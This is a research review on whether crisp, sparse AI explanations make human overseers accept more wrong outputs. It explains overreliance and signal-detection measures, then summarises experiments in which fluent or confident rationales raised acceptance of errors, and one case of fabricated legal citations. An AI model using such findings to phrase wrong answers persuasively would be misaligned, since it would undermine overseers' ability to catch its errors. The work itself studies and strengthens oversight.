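# Do crisp, sparse explanations make human overseers overtrust AI outputs?

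## What does it mean to overtrust an AI output, and how is it measured?

People who check AI outputs often see a short explanation beside them, such as a sentence of reasoning, a highlighted passage or a list of a few factors. Suppose a rater has a thirty-page lease and an AI answer about whether the tenant may give notice now, and must accept or reject the answer. The answer is yes, and the only reason given is that clause 9 sets a notice period of one month. Clause 9 does set that period, but clause 3 rules out notice during the first year, and this tenant moved in five months ago. The answer is wrong even though the reason given for it is true and quick to read and confirm.

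Researchers who study human oversight of AI examine how often people in the rater's position let such an answer through, and whether brief, clean explanations make that more likely. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when its workings or outputs create risks. Anyone who does this is an overseer, though individual studies often use "rater" or "judge". Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems. An overseer may have to take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or, most demanding, work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. The lease rater's job is to detect errors. According to Gaube and colleagues, success at this depends on how detectable the errors are, the overseer's ability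 to spot them and the interventions available. An explanation most directly affects detectability, since it can make an error easier or harder to notice.

In this literature, an explanation is any material that accompanies an output and purports to account for it. A rationale is a written reason, like the line about clause 9. A highlight is a marking on the input, such as coloured words in a review, an outlined region of a scan or a path drawn through a maze. A feature-based explanation is a short list of the input factors that supposedly drove a prediction, such as a defendant's age and number of earlier arrests. An explanation is faithful if it shows what actually produced the output. The line about clause 9 may be unfaithful, because the system may have arrived at "yes" from the fact that most leases in its training data allowed notice at any time, and added the line afterwards.

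### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Overtrust means believing an output, or a system, more than its reliability warrants. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also treats overreliance as a behaviour, regardless of what the person feels. Its examples include lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up.

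Trust and reliance do not always match. A rater with forty leases to review may doubt the system and still accept its answer because checking takes time. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust that people rely on a system. Another rater may trust the system blindly and accept ten answers that all happen to be right. Counting the wrong answers accepted would miss that rater's overtrust.

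Automation bias is the older and broader idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, defines it as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Studies of aviation and of monitoring tasks, many of them older than current AI, found that it leads people to act on wrong advice, which human-factors researchers call errors of commission, and to miss problems that the automated aid did not flag, which they call errors of omission. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) applies both terms to language models that use the output of other software.

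The lease rater could make either error. Accepting "yes" because the system proposed it, even though clause 3 contradicts it, would be an error of commission. Never opening clause 3, because nothing on the screen pointed to it, would be an error of omission. Counting accepted and rejected outputs doesn't distinguish the two errors, since both are recorded as accepting a wrong output. The difference matters for explanations because a false reason probably calls for a different remedy than a true reason that leaves something out.

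Bengio and colleagues also report a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort and when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. Much of the later argument about explanations depends on a related kind of effort, called verification cost, which is the time and work it takes to find out whether an output is right. The size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so there is no general figure to compare a new interface against.

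### Six properties behind "crisp" and "sparse"

A crisp explanation is worded clearly and fluently and states its reason without hedging. A sparse explanation includes only a few of the factors or steps behind an output. The two properties tend to occur together, since a one-line reason has little room for a hedge or a second consideration, but an explanation can have one without the other. For example, a proof in forty short, plain steps is crisp but not sparse, while "Something in clause 9, I think, though the drafting is odd" is sparse but hardly crisp.

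Unpacked further, the pair covers at least six properties, and the lease rationale could vary on each of them.

| Property | What varies | The lease rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words | The point about clause 9 in ten words or in eighty |
| Number of factors | How many considerations appear | Clause 9 alone, or clause 9, the deposit and the payment record |
| Clarity | How easily the text reads | Plain English, or the legal wording of the lease |
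| Expressed certainty | Presence or absence of hedges | "Clause 9 settles this", or "clause 9 probably settles this" |
| Completeness | Whether something that bears on the answer is missing | With clause 3, or without it |
| Ease of checking | Work needed to test the explanation | A link that opens the clause, or a bare assertion |

Adding factors does not necessarily make an explanation more complete. The version with the deposit and the payment record contains three factors but omits the one that decides the case, while a list of two factors is complete if only two count. Expressed certainty is also an unreliable sign of correctness. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models can state invented content as fluently and confidently as facts, and that fluent, factually accurate output can still have gaps in its logic.

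An explanation's length does not determine how easy it is to check, either. A route through a maze can be given as turn-by-turn directions or as a line drawn on the maze. Both convey the same route, but Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes the line as taking much less effort to check. In the lease case, a reader can confirm the stated reason in seconds by looking at clause 9, but confirming that the answer is right still takes a search of thirty pages.

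An experiment may vary only one of these properties, but more often it varies several at once. Researchers who cut a rationale from eighty words to ten will usually have removed factors and hedges too, so any change in what people accept reflects the combined effect of these cuts. Adding "probably" to an otherwise fixed text tests the effect of expressed certainty, not sparseness. Comparing highlights with no highlights doesn't show how a sparse set of highlights would perform against a full one.

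### Counting the wrong outputs that people accept

Given outputs whose correctness the researcher already knows, two shares describe what an overseer does with them:

overreliance = P(accept | wrong)

underreliance = P(reject | right)

The bar means "given that the output is", so overreliance is a share of only the wrong outputs, and underreliance is a share of only the right ones. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) call the rate at which people follow incorrect advice the false alarm rate, which is the same as overreliance. They call the rate at which people follow correct advice the hit rate, which is one minus underreliance.

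Those labels come from signal detection theory, a statistical account of how observers tell a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it to study overseers. In this theory, each output gives the overseer an impression of how sound it is. Right outputs tend to look sounder than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap, like two bell curves set a little apart. The overseer accepts any output that looks sounder than some cut-off. The overseer's decisions therefore depend on two separate factors, the distance between the curves and the position of the cut-off.

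The distance between the curves is discrimination, written d′:

d′ = z(P(accept | right)) − z(P(accept | wrong))

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that the unit is the standard deviation. A d′ of 0 means that the overseer cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones at all. The position of the cut-off, c, is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. Benk and Miller (2026) also use these formulas in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. In Berger and colleagues' application to AI advice, a negative c means that the overseer leans towards accepting the advice, and a positive c towards rejecting it.

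Suppose an overseer first judges 100 AI outputs without explanations, 80 of them right and 20 wrong, and then judges a comparable set with explanations. These figures are invented but plausible.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Correct decisions | 76% | 82% |
| Underreliance | 20% | 5% |
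| Overreliance | 40% | 70% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Cut-off (c) | −0.29 | −1.08 |

With explanations, the overseer's share of correct decisions, the usual measure, rose from 76% to 82%, but the share of wrong outputs they accepted also rose, from 40% to 70%. Their ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones hardly changed. Their cut-off for accepting any output dropped, and because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by four to one, accepting more of both raised the total number of correct decisions. Someone who accepted all 100 outputs unread would make 80% correct decisions, more than the overseer made without explanations, but would catch none of the 20 errors, while that overseer caught 12.

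The gain also depends on how many outputs are right to begin with. Keep the acceptance rates exactly as they are and give the overseer 50 right outputs and 50 wrong ones. Without explanations the overseer accepts 40 right outputs and rejects 30 wrong ones, which makes 70% correct decisions. With explanations the expected figures are 47.5 and 15, or 62.5%. The same explanations, with the same effect on the same person, now lower accuracy by 7.5 points. In general, if p is the share of outputs that are right,

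accuracy = p × P(accept | right) + (1 − p) × P(reject | wrong)

and in this example the explanations change accuracy by 0.15p − 0.30(1 − p). That expression is zero at p = 2/3. Above two thirds the explanations look helpful, below it harmful, and the overseer has behaved identically throughout.

Accuracy also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. In the set with 80 right outputs, the explanations prevent 12 wrongful rejections but add 6 wrongful acceptances. If accepting a wrong output does more than twice the damage of rejecting a right one, the overseer did better without the explanations. That condition is easy to meet in most uses of oversight. When the overseer rejects a right answer, someone has to look at it again, but accepting a wrong one may cost the tenant several months' rent.

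The share of outputs people accept is no better a guide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how the share of AI recommendations that people follow limits the accuracy they can reach together with the AI. In the example, the overseer without explanations accepts 72 of 100 outputs, so between 52% and 92% of decisions could be correct, depending on which 72 are accepted. With explanations, the overseer accepts 90, and the range narrows to between 70% and 90%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar separation without the bell curves. It defines reliance as the probability of following the AI, and divides the shortfall from a rational decision-maker's payoff into a part due to following the AI too much or too little and a part due to telling cases apart badly.

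The cut-off can also shift with little visible change in accuracy in real experiments. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of sixteen words. Some worked alone, and others received recommendations that were right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before saying a theme was present. Greater knowledge of the task went with better discrimination but made no difference to the cut-off. A "hit" in this study meant spotting a theme that was present, so the shift was in people's readiness to say they saw a theme, which is related to their readiness to accept an AI output but not the same.

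People do not always lean towards accepting AI outputs. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with over 41,000 judgements on matters from skin lesions to deepfakes. When correct AI advice contradicted a person's own answer, people adopted it only 34% of the time. When the advice was wrong and their own answer was right, they kept their answer 80% of the time. Under the formula above, those rates give a d′ of only about 0.4 and a cut-off well on the side of rejection. So people who are poor at telling right advice from wrong can accept too little of it as well as too much, and accepting more would have improved accuracy in many of these tasks. However, the figures cover only disagreements, so they leave out the wrong outputs that people accepted because they had already made the same mistake.

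In its basic form, d′ assumes two bell curves of equal width, which real impressions may not follow. It also has no finite value when an overseer accepts all or none of the outputs of one kind, because z of 0 or 1 is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* applied the usual correction in 2022, replacing a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. If an overseer rejected all of ten wrong outputs, the formula would use an overreliance rate of 5% instead of 0. When n is small, the result therefore depends considerably on the correction.

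### First answers, open-ended text and trust ratings

Many researchers ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI output, as did 20 of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026). Having this first answer allows a stricter measure of overreliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues that counts overreliance only when a person starts out right, receives wrong advice and switches to it. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps their answer. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person takes the advice. The scheme excludes cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start, since nobody can know whether the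 advice had any influence.

The choice between these measures can change a result considerably. Suppose that 8 of the 14 wrong outputs the overseer accepted with explanations in the example matched the mistake the overseer would have made anyway. All 14 count as overreliance under P(accept | wrong), but only 6 do under the stricter scheme. Raees and Papangelis found that ten studies used each approach and two used another, so two papers that both report "overreliance" may not be counting the same decisions. The stricter scheme isolates the influence of the advice, but it fits less well where the overseer has no first answer to give. This situation arises in scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks people cannot easily judge unaided. P(accept | wrong) remains usable there, provided that a comparison group judges similar outputs without the explanation.

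Both approaches assume that an output is either right or wrong, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that much of what language models write is neither. A person may keep one paragraph of a draft, rewrite another and distrust a single figure, and a yes-or-no record of acceptance would not capture these differences. They suggest also measuring how much of the text remains in the final version and whether people open the sources. These additions seem sensible but are harder to interpret, because a person who keeps every word of a correct draft has done nothing wrong. Accept-or-reject measures work best for tasks with a known answer, and we can only infer whether findings from those tasks apply to long reports or code.

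Trust ratings can be collected without knowing the correct answers, which may be one reason they are popular. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey, found that self-reported trust was the most common measure and noted several studies in which it diverged from what people did. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) recommends measuring the two separately, using questionnaires for trust as an attitude and observed decisions for reliance as a behaviour. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the correlation between trust and dependence across people and found it quite low on average, meaning that more trusting people did not necessarily depend more on the automation.

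Two experiments from 2026 show how far trust ratings can differ from behaviour. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Ratings in that study did mostly track behaviour, but here a researcher with only the questionnaire would have concluded that participants had recognised that the assistant was unhelpful. *Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking study, found a moderate positive correlation (0.43) between trust and agreement with the AI across all participants. Within each of the three groups, which saw different versions of the explanation or none, the correlation was negative (−0.35 in two of them). This reversal is hard to interpret, but it does mean that a higher average trust rating for one kind of explanation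 would be weak evidence that people accepted more of its wrong outputs. Overall accuracy doesn't measure overtrust either, since it rose in the worked example while overreliance went from 40% to 70%. To show whether an explanation misleads overseers, a study has to report what people did with wrong outputs separately from right ones.

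## Does adding any explanation make people accept more wrong answers?

Suppose the rater with the thirty-page lease had received only the word "yes". Researchers first need to know whether adding any reason makes the rater more likely to accept that wrong answer. Then they can ask whether the short line about clause 9 misleads more than a longer one would.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran an early experiment on this question with 1,626 people recruited online. In two tasks, participants decided whether a review of a beer or a book was mostly positive or negative. In a third, they answered multiple-choice logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. An AI recommended an answer each time. It was about as accurate as an unaided person, with 42 of 50 reviews right in each review task and 13 of 20 logic questions. One group saw the recommendation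 and the AI's confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation. Reviews had coloured highlights on the words that weighed most in the prediction, and logic questions had a justification of at most two sentences. A member of the research team prepared these justifications for both the AI's right and wrong answers.

Bansal and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly change people's overall accuracy in any of three tasks: beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions. On beer reviews, for example, people averaged 89% without explanations and 88% with them. But on beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw a reason for the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The researchers concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. On book reviews, however, explanations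 raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong.

The evidence about mistakes comes from only eight wrong AI outputs in each review task and seven among the logic questions. Errors on the logic questions are also weaker evidence that people accepted the AI's answer, because each question had four options and a participant could reject the AI's wrong answer and still pick another wrong one. In the review tasks, the only options were positive and negative, so anyone who answered wrongly after bad advice had accepted it.

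Even so, the result changed how to read earlier studies, which had often reported that explanations improve decisions. Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight such studies and noted that in every one, the AI alone would have done better than the human and AI did together. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own, close to guessing, while the AI was right 87.0% of the time and the two together 74.6%. With an AI that much better than the people it advised, explanations could have produced the gains in those studies simply by making people more willing to follow the AI.

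### A paragraph of reasons from a language model

Unlike older AI systems that highlight words, a language model usually follows its answer with a paragraph of supporting detail. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how such explanations affect people. They preregistered the experiment, fixing their main analyses before collecting the data. Each of 308 participants answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw one response from a fictional model named Theta, which was right half the time. The response gave the answer alone or with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT to justify either the right or the wrong answer in one paragraph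 of 180 words.

The table shows the share of Theta's answers that participants accepted. The last two columns show discrimination and cut-off, calculated from those percentages using the formulas for each. These values are approximate because the calculation treats the whole group as one overseer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (d′) | Cut-off (c) |
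|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Participants who saw bare answers accepted more wrong ones than right ones, which is why d′ starts below zero. The researchers had kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6. With or without sources, the explanation lowered participants' cut-off for accepting an answer by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Sources mainly helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, and they are the only addition in the table that raised acceptance of right answers while lowering acceptance of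 wrong ones.

Without sources, people's accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, rose from 44.5% to 47.7% when Theta's answers came with explanations. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the explanations did more harm than good only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 2.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one (the 11-point gain in accuracy on right answers divided by the 4.6-point loss on wrong ones).

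The participants' ratings suggest that they could tell little from the explanations about whether an answer was right. On a seven-point scale, they rated the justification at 5.52 when Theta explained a right answer and 5.51 when it explained a wrong one. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, they were more confident in their final choice than when it came alone (5.47 against 4.92), and fewer wanted to ask a follow-up question (27.6% against 65.3%). The lower interest in follow-up questions matters for oversight because asking one might reveal the error.

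Acceptance may have risen partly because participants distrusted answers without explanations, not because the explanations persuaded them. In their comments, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one of them said that the missing explanation made the answer too hard to trust. Every participant saw both kinds of response, so the one-line answers may have seemed inadequate next to the longer ones. A group that saw only one-line answers might have accepted more of them, which would have made the measured effect of explanations smaller.

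The 4.6-point rise in accepted wrong answers also averages over two kinds of explanation, because three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil question, for example, Theta answered yes and then put Brazil's population at around 213 million and South America's at around 430 million, which is about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a self-contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. They accepted about 73% of wrong answers without any explanation, when responses with and without sources are pooled. So a consistent explanation seems to have raised acceptance of wrong answers by around 10 points. But the researchers did not plant the contradictions, and the three questions where they appeared may have differed from the rest in other ways.

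The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click any, though people who click may be more careful to begin with. All the links led to real, relevant pages that mostly gave accurate information. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant links could have the opposite effect by making a response look better supported than it is.

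### Flawed reasons and confident ones

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people six factual questions, each with a language model's answer and a step-by-step rationale, and asked them to accept or reject each answer. The researchers had put a factual or logical error in half of the rationales. Flawed and correct rationales were of similar length. Some ended with a sentence expressing certainty, some with a sentence expressing doubt, and the rest with neither.

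Participants accepted 94% of answers with a sound rationale and 86% of answers with a flawed one. A flawed rationale can accompany a correct answer, so the 86% does not measure overreliance. In Sun and colleagues' example, the flawed rationale places Miami in California but still concludes, correctly, that Miami is not on the American West Coast. Anyone who rejected that answer because of the bad reasoning added to underreliance. The difference in acceptance does show that people read the rationales closely enough for an error in them to change some decisions.

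The closing sentence had at least as large an effect. Acceptance was 96% when that sentence expressed certainty about the reasoning, 91% when there was no such sentence and 84% when it expressed some doubt. The researchers attached these sentences to sound and flawed rationales alike, and a sentence such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question" contains no information about Miami. The 12-point gap between certainty and doubt therefore comes from expressed certainty alone, which is one of the properties that make an explanation crisp. Whether the rationale appeared at once, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference.

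Every participant in this experiment saw some kind of rationale or could open one, so the results can show how people respond when a rationale is available, but not how adding one changes their response. The sample was also small, and acceptance rates were so close to the maximum that there was little room for differences to appear.

### Following the AI when it recommends rejection

Trivia questions have one right answer and little practical consequence. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations in a real selection process. MIT Solve, a platform that supports social ventures, had to decide which entries to a global health competition should advance to the next round. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 of the entries and made 3,002 decisions. They made some decisions unaided,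 some with only a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some with the same recommendation and a written rationale, which the researchers call a narrative. The researchers judged these decisions against expert evaluations of the entries.

Seeing a recommendation, even without a narrative, made evaluators much more likely to agree with the AI. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the 2026 version of the study, unaided evaluators reached the same verdict as the AI 54% of the time. When they saw a recommendation, they agreed about 75% of the time, and the rate was roughly the same with and without a narrative.

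The narratives changed which recommendations people followed. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that evaluators became especially likely to follow the AI when it recommended rejection and explained why. Because they accepted more rejections, both right and wrong, they advanced fewer weak entries and turned down more good ones. If overall agreement stayed near 75%, the narratives cannot have made people much more compliant in general. For a competition that hopes to find unusual ideas, this shift towards rejection is probably worse than a general rise in accepting the AI's recommendations.

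In ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gave figures for wrong rejections, cases in which the AI advised against an entry that the experts rated highly. Evaluators who saw only the recommendation overrode 80% of these rejections, while those who also saw a narrative overrode 40%. People therefore accepted 60% of wrong rejections with a narrative, compared with 20% without one. This is by far the largest effect of an explanation in any of these experiments, but it calls for some caution because Ayoubi did not say how many decisions the percentages cover, and the AI can have wrongly rejected only some of the 48 entries. "Wrong" also means that the experts disagreed, which is a weaker standard than a population figure that anyone can look up.

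In both versions of their paper, Lane and colleagues found that adding narratives to AI recommendations did not improve decisions, but the later version is less favourable to narratives. In 2025 they reported that evaluators did better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the recommendations included narratives. In the 2026 version, as Wright quotes it, only bare recommendations improved decisions.

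In an earlier analysis of the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues separated objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, from subjective ones, which call for personal judgement. On objective criteria, evaluators followed the AI about equally often with and without a narrative. On subjective criteria, they followed it 12 percentage points more often with one. The pattern was the same among the 72 experts and the 156 community screeners. But mouse-tracking data showed that evaluators who clicked more when the AI failed an entry on objective grounds were more likely to override it, especially when they had a narrative. They may have found faults in the narrative, or they may have clicked more because they already had doubts.

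*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) advises firms to withhold AI rationales when people screen ideas. That is reasonable where the main danger is throwing out something good on the AI's advice. As a general rule, it would lead people to reject more right answers. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment rejected about a third of right answers that came without an explanation or sources, and about a fifth of those that came with an explanation. Berger and colleagues' pooled data also suggest that accepting too little AI advice is a common problem.

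### Where the effect is weak or absent

Researchers can easily overstate the evidence that explanations make people rely on AI, as an experiment by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues shows. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) traces its history. Participants who received a fluent explanation caught the AI's mistakes 16.2% of the time, while those who received a number for the AI's confidence caught 37.5%. The first version of the paper, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, presented fluent explanations as a systematic cause of reliance. In August 2026 the researchers replaced it with a version that kept both percentages but reported that the differences between the four kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). If the kind of support made no difference, gaps at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eighteen. In the new abstract,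 the researchers conclude that no single kind of support works everywhere.

The result is still suggestive, but a confidence number is itself useful because it can help people identify the outputs most likely to be wrong. When people catch fewer errors with an explanation than with such a number, the explanation may have misled them, or they may just have lacked the number's help. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the confidence number to everyone who had AI help, so the explanation was added to the number rather than replacing it. Kim and colleagues used no confidence number. These designs measure different things, which a single figure for "the effect of explanations" would mix together.

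In another experiment from May 2026, Laura Marusich and colleagues tested narrative explanations from a language model. According to ScienceToStartup, a site that summarises new papers, the explanations did not improve accuracy and made people rely more on the AI, even when it was wrong. This agrees with most of the other experiments. If we count this one, whose task is unspecified, explanations raised acceptance of at least some wrong outputs in four experiments. The known tasks involved review sentiment, logic questions, obscure facts and the merits of new ventures. Kim and colleagues' participants did, however, gain about three points in accuracy.

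The exceptions give some idea of when the effect doesn't appear. Narratives made no difference to how often evaluators followed the AI on objective criteria, where they could compare the AI's statement with the application. On book reviews, explanations helped people catch the AI's errors. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see that the AI was wrong about those reviews and then learned to rely on it less. They could learn this because they found out after every item whether they had been right. Book-review participants were also the most likely to report ignoring the AI.

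Explanations seem able to mislead people on easy tasks as well as hard ones. They lowered accuracy on the AI's errors in beer reviews but raised it in book reviews, though the two tasks were about equally easy. Unaided people in a pilot judged 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews correctly. If the difference is real, it probably comes from how obvious the AI's particular mistakes were. With eight mistakes in each task, it could also be an accident of which reviews the researchers picked.

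The claim that explanations raise acceptance therefore holds best when an overseer can't easily see that an output is wrong and the explanation has no visible fault. The lease rater is in that position, because the rater sees a true statement about clause 9 and no contradiction. Even then, the size of the effect is uncertain. Explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 points in the preregistered experiment, by perhaps 10 when the explanation was consistent, and by 40 for one kind of error in venture screening.

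## Are short written explanations more misleading than long ones?

Giving any reason for an AI answer tends to make people accept more answers, including wrong ones, but the length of the reason might still matter. Suppose the lease rater receives either ten words about clause 9 or a full page on the notice period, the deposit and the payment record, and both end in the same wrong "yes". Either version could plausibly do more harm. The short one leaves out more, so the rater has less material in which to notice a mistake. The long one looks like more work went into it, and a rater who tires of reading may assume that the rest is sound.

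### Longer texts and more confident readers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied the length of explanations and their expressed certainty in the same experiment. Each of the 179 participants saw 40 questions, each with a language model's answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some participants got multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional level, and others got trivia questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 63% of the answers in the question pool were right.

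Each answer came in one of nine forms, which combined three levels of certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. The shortest forms stated only the answer and the certainty, in a median of nine words. Depending on the model, the median was 24 to 34 words for short explanations and 64 to 115 for long ones.

People were more confident in the answers when they read short explanations than when they read bare statements, and most confident when they read long explanations. Steyvers and colleagues reported the evidence for these differences as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference. The factor was over 100 for short explanations against bare statements and 25 for long explanations against short ones. Anything above 10 counts as strong evidence that a difference exists, but a Bayes factor does not measure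 how large the difference is.

The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data were about four times as likely if length made no difference as if it did. Longer texts therefore raised confidence in both right and wrong answers.

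These results concern overtrust more directly than overreliance, because a change in confidence may not change a decision. Someone whose confidence in a wrong answer rises from 60% to 70% would probably have accepted it anyway. The participants also knew little that could help them check the answers. When they chose a different answer from the model's on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Readers in that position may rely on length because they have few other cues.

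The short and long explanations also differed in more than length, because the model wrote each version from scratch and could use different arguments. One question concerned two carts that collide and stick together. In the long, unsure explanation, the model first doubted the right answer and then gave a reason for returning to it. In the short, unsure one, it gave only the doubt and then named a different option as correct. A reader would have good reason to trust that version less, whatever its length.

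Expressed certainty had a clear effect too, with a Bayes factor over 100 for each step from "not sure" to "sure". Steyvers and colleagues simulated an interface that matched the wording to the model's internal confidence by keeping only the responses in which the two agreed. The AUC was then between 0.65 and 0.69, compared with about 0.6 for people who had seen the models' ordinary explanations. Matching the wording to the model's confidence seems to have helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones more than adding dozens of words to the explanation did.

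Longer texts can change decisions as well as confidence. In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2025), people chose routes with the help of AI recommendations explained in Japanese. They accepted more recommendations when the explanation had 300 or 1,000 characters than when it had 50, but acceptance did not differ among 100, 300 and 1,000 characters. The researchers suggest that extra text stops affecting acceptance at about 100 characters, or roughly 50 English words. The threshold could be somewhat higher, since they reported a gain over 50 characters only at 300 and 1,000. Trust ratings did not vary with length.

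Choosing a route is a matter of preference, so no recommendation in this task was wrong. The experiment can therefore show that very short explanations persuade fewer people, but not that they lead people to accept fewer wrong recommendations. Its threshold fits the other experiment reasonably well, since Steyvers and colleagues' short explanations were under 50 words and their long ones were over.

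### Planted errors in texts of 42 to 150 words

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many wrong outputs people accepted at each explanation length, which neither of the earlier experiments did. The researchers gave 24 professionals 15 items adapted from the Watson-Glaser test of critical thinking, which employers use to assess job applicants. A typical item asks whether a statement depends on a particular assumption. Each item came with an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion from GPT-5, and participants judged whether the response was correct. Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning before it.

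The table gives the probabilities the researchers estimated with a statistical model, and 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column gives discrimination, calculated from those estimates.

| Length of response | Wrong responses caught | Right responses accepted | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% (12.7–42.2) | 71.5% (53.3–84.7) | −0.12 |
| Medium | 54.2% (36.2–71.3) | 81.1% (72.2–87.6) | 0.99 |
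| Long | 30.7% (16.9–49.1) | 79.5% (54.2–92.7) | 0.32 |

On these figures, overreliance was about 75% for short responses, 46% for medium ones and 69% for long ones. People could not distinguish correct short responses from incorrect ones at all. This is the most direct support for the idea that brevity misleads people, but overreliance was almost as high for long responses, and the study's design does not rule out other explanations.

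The researchers sorted GPT-5's responses into thirds by length rather than writing each response at several lengths, so the three groups also contained different questions. Each group had only two or three of the seven wrong responses, and one error that was unusually easy to spot in the middle group could have produced much of the peak. The statistical model allowed for differences in difficulty between questions, but with so few questions it can hardly separate difficulty from length. The intervals are wide, and the one for medium responses overlaps both of the others. In the researchers' favour, they had predicted an advantage for medium length before they saw the results.

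The responses also covered a narrow range of lengths, from 42 to 150 words, and a response that counts as long in one experiment may count as short in another. The longest response was shorter than the 180-word paragraphs in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and the shortest was longer than the short explanations that Steyvers and colleagues used.

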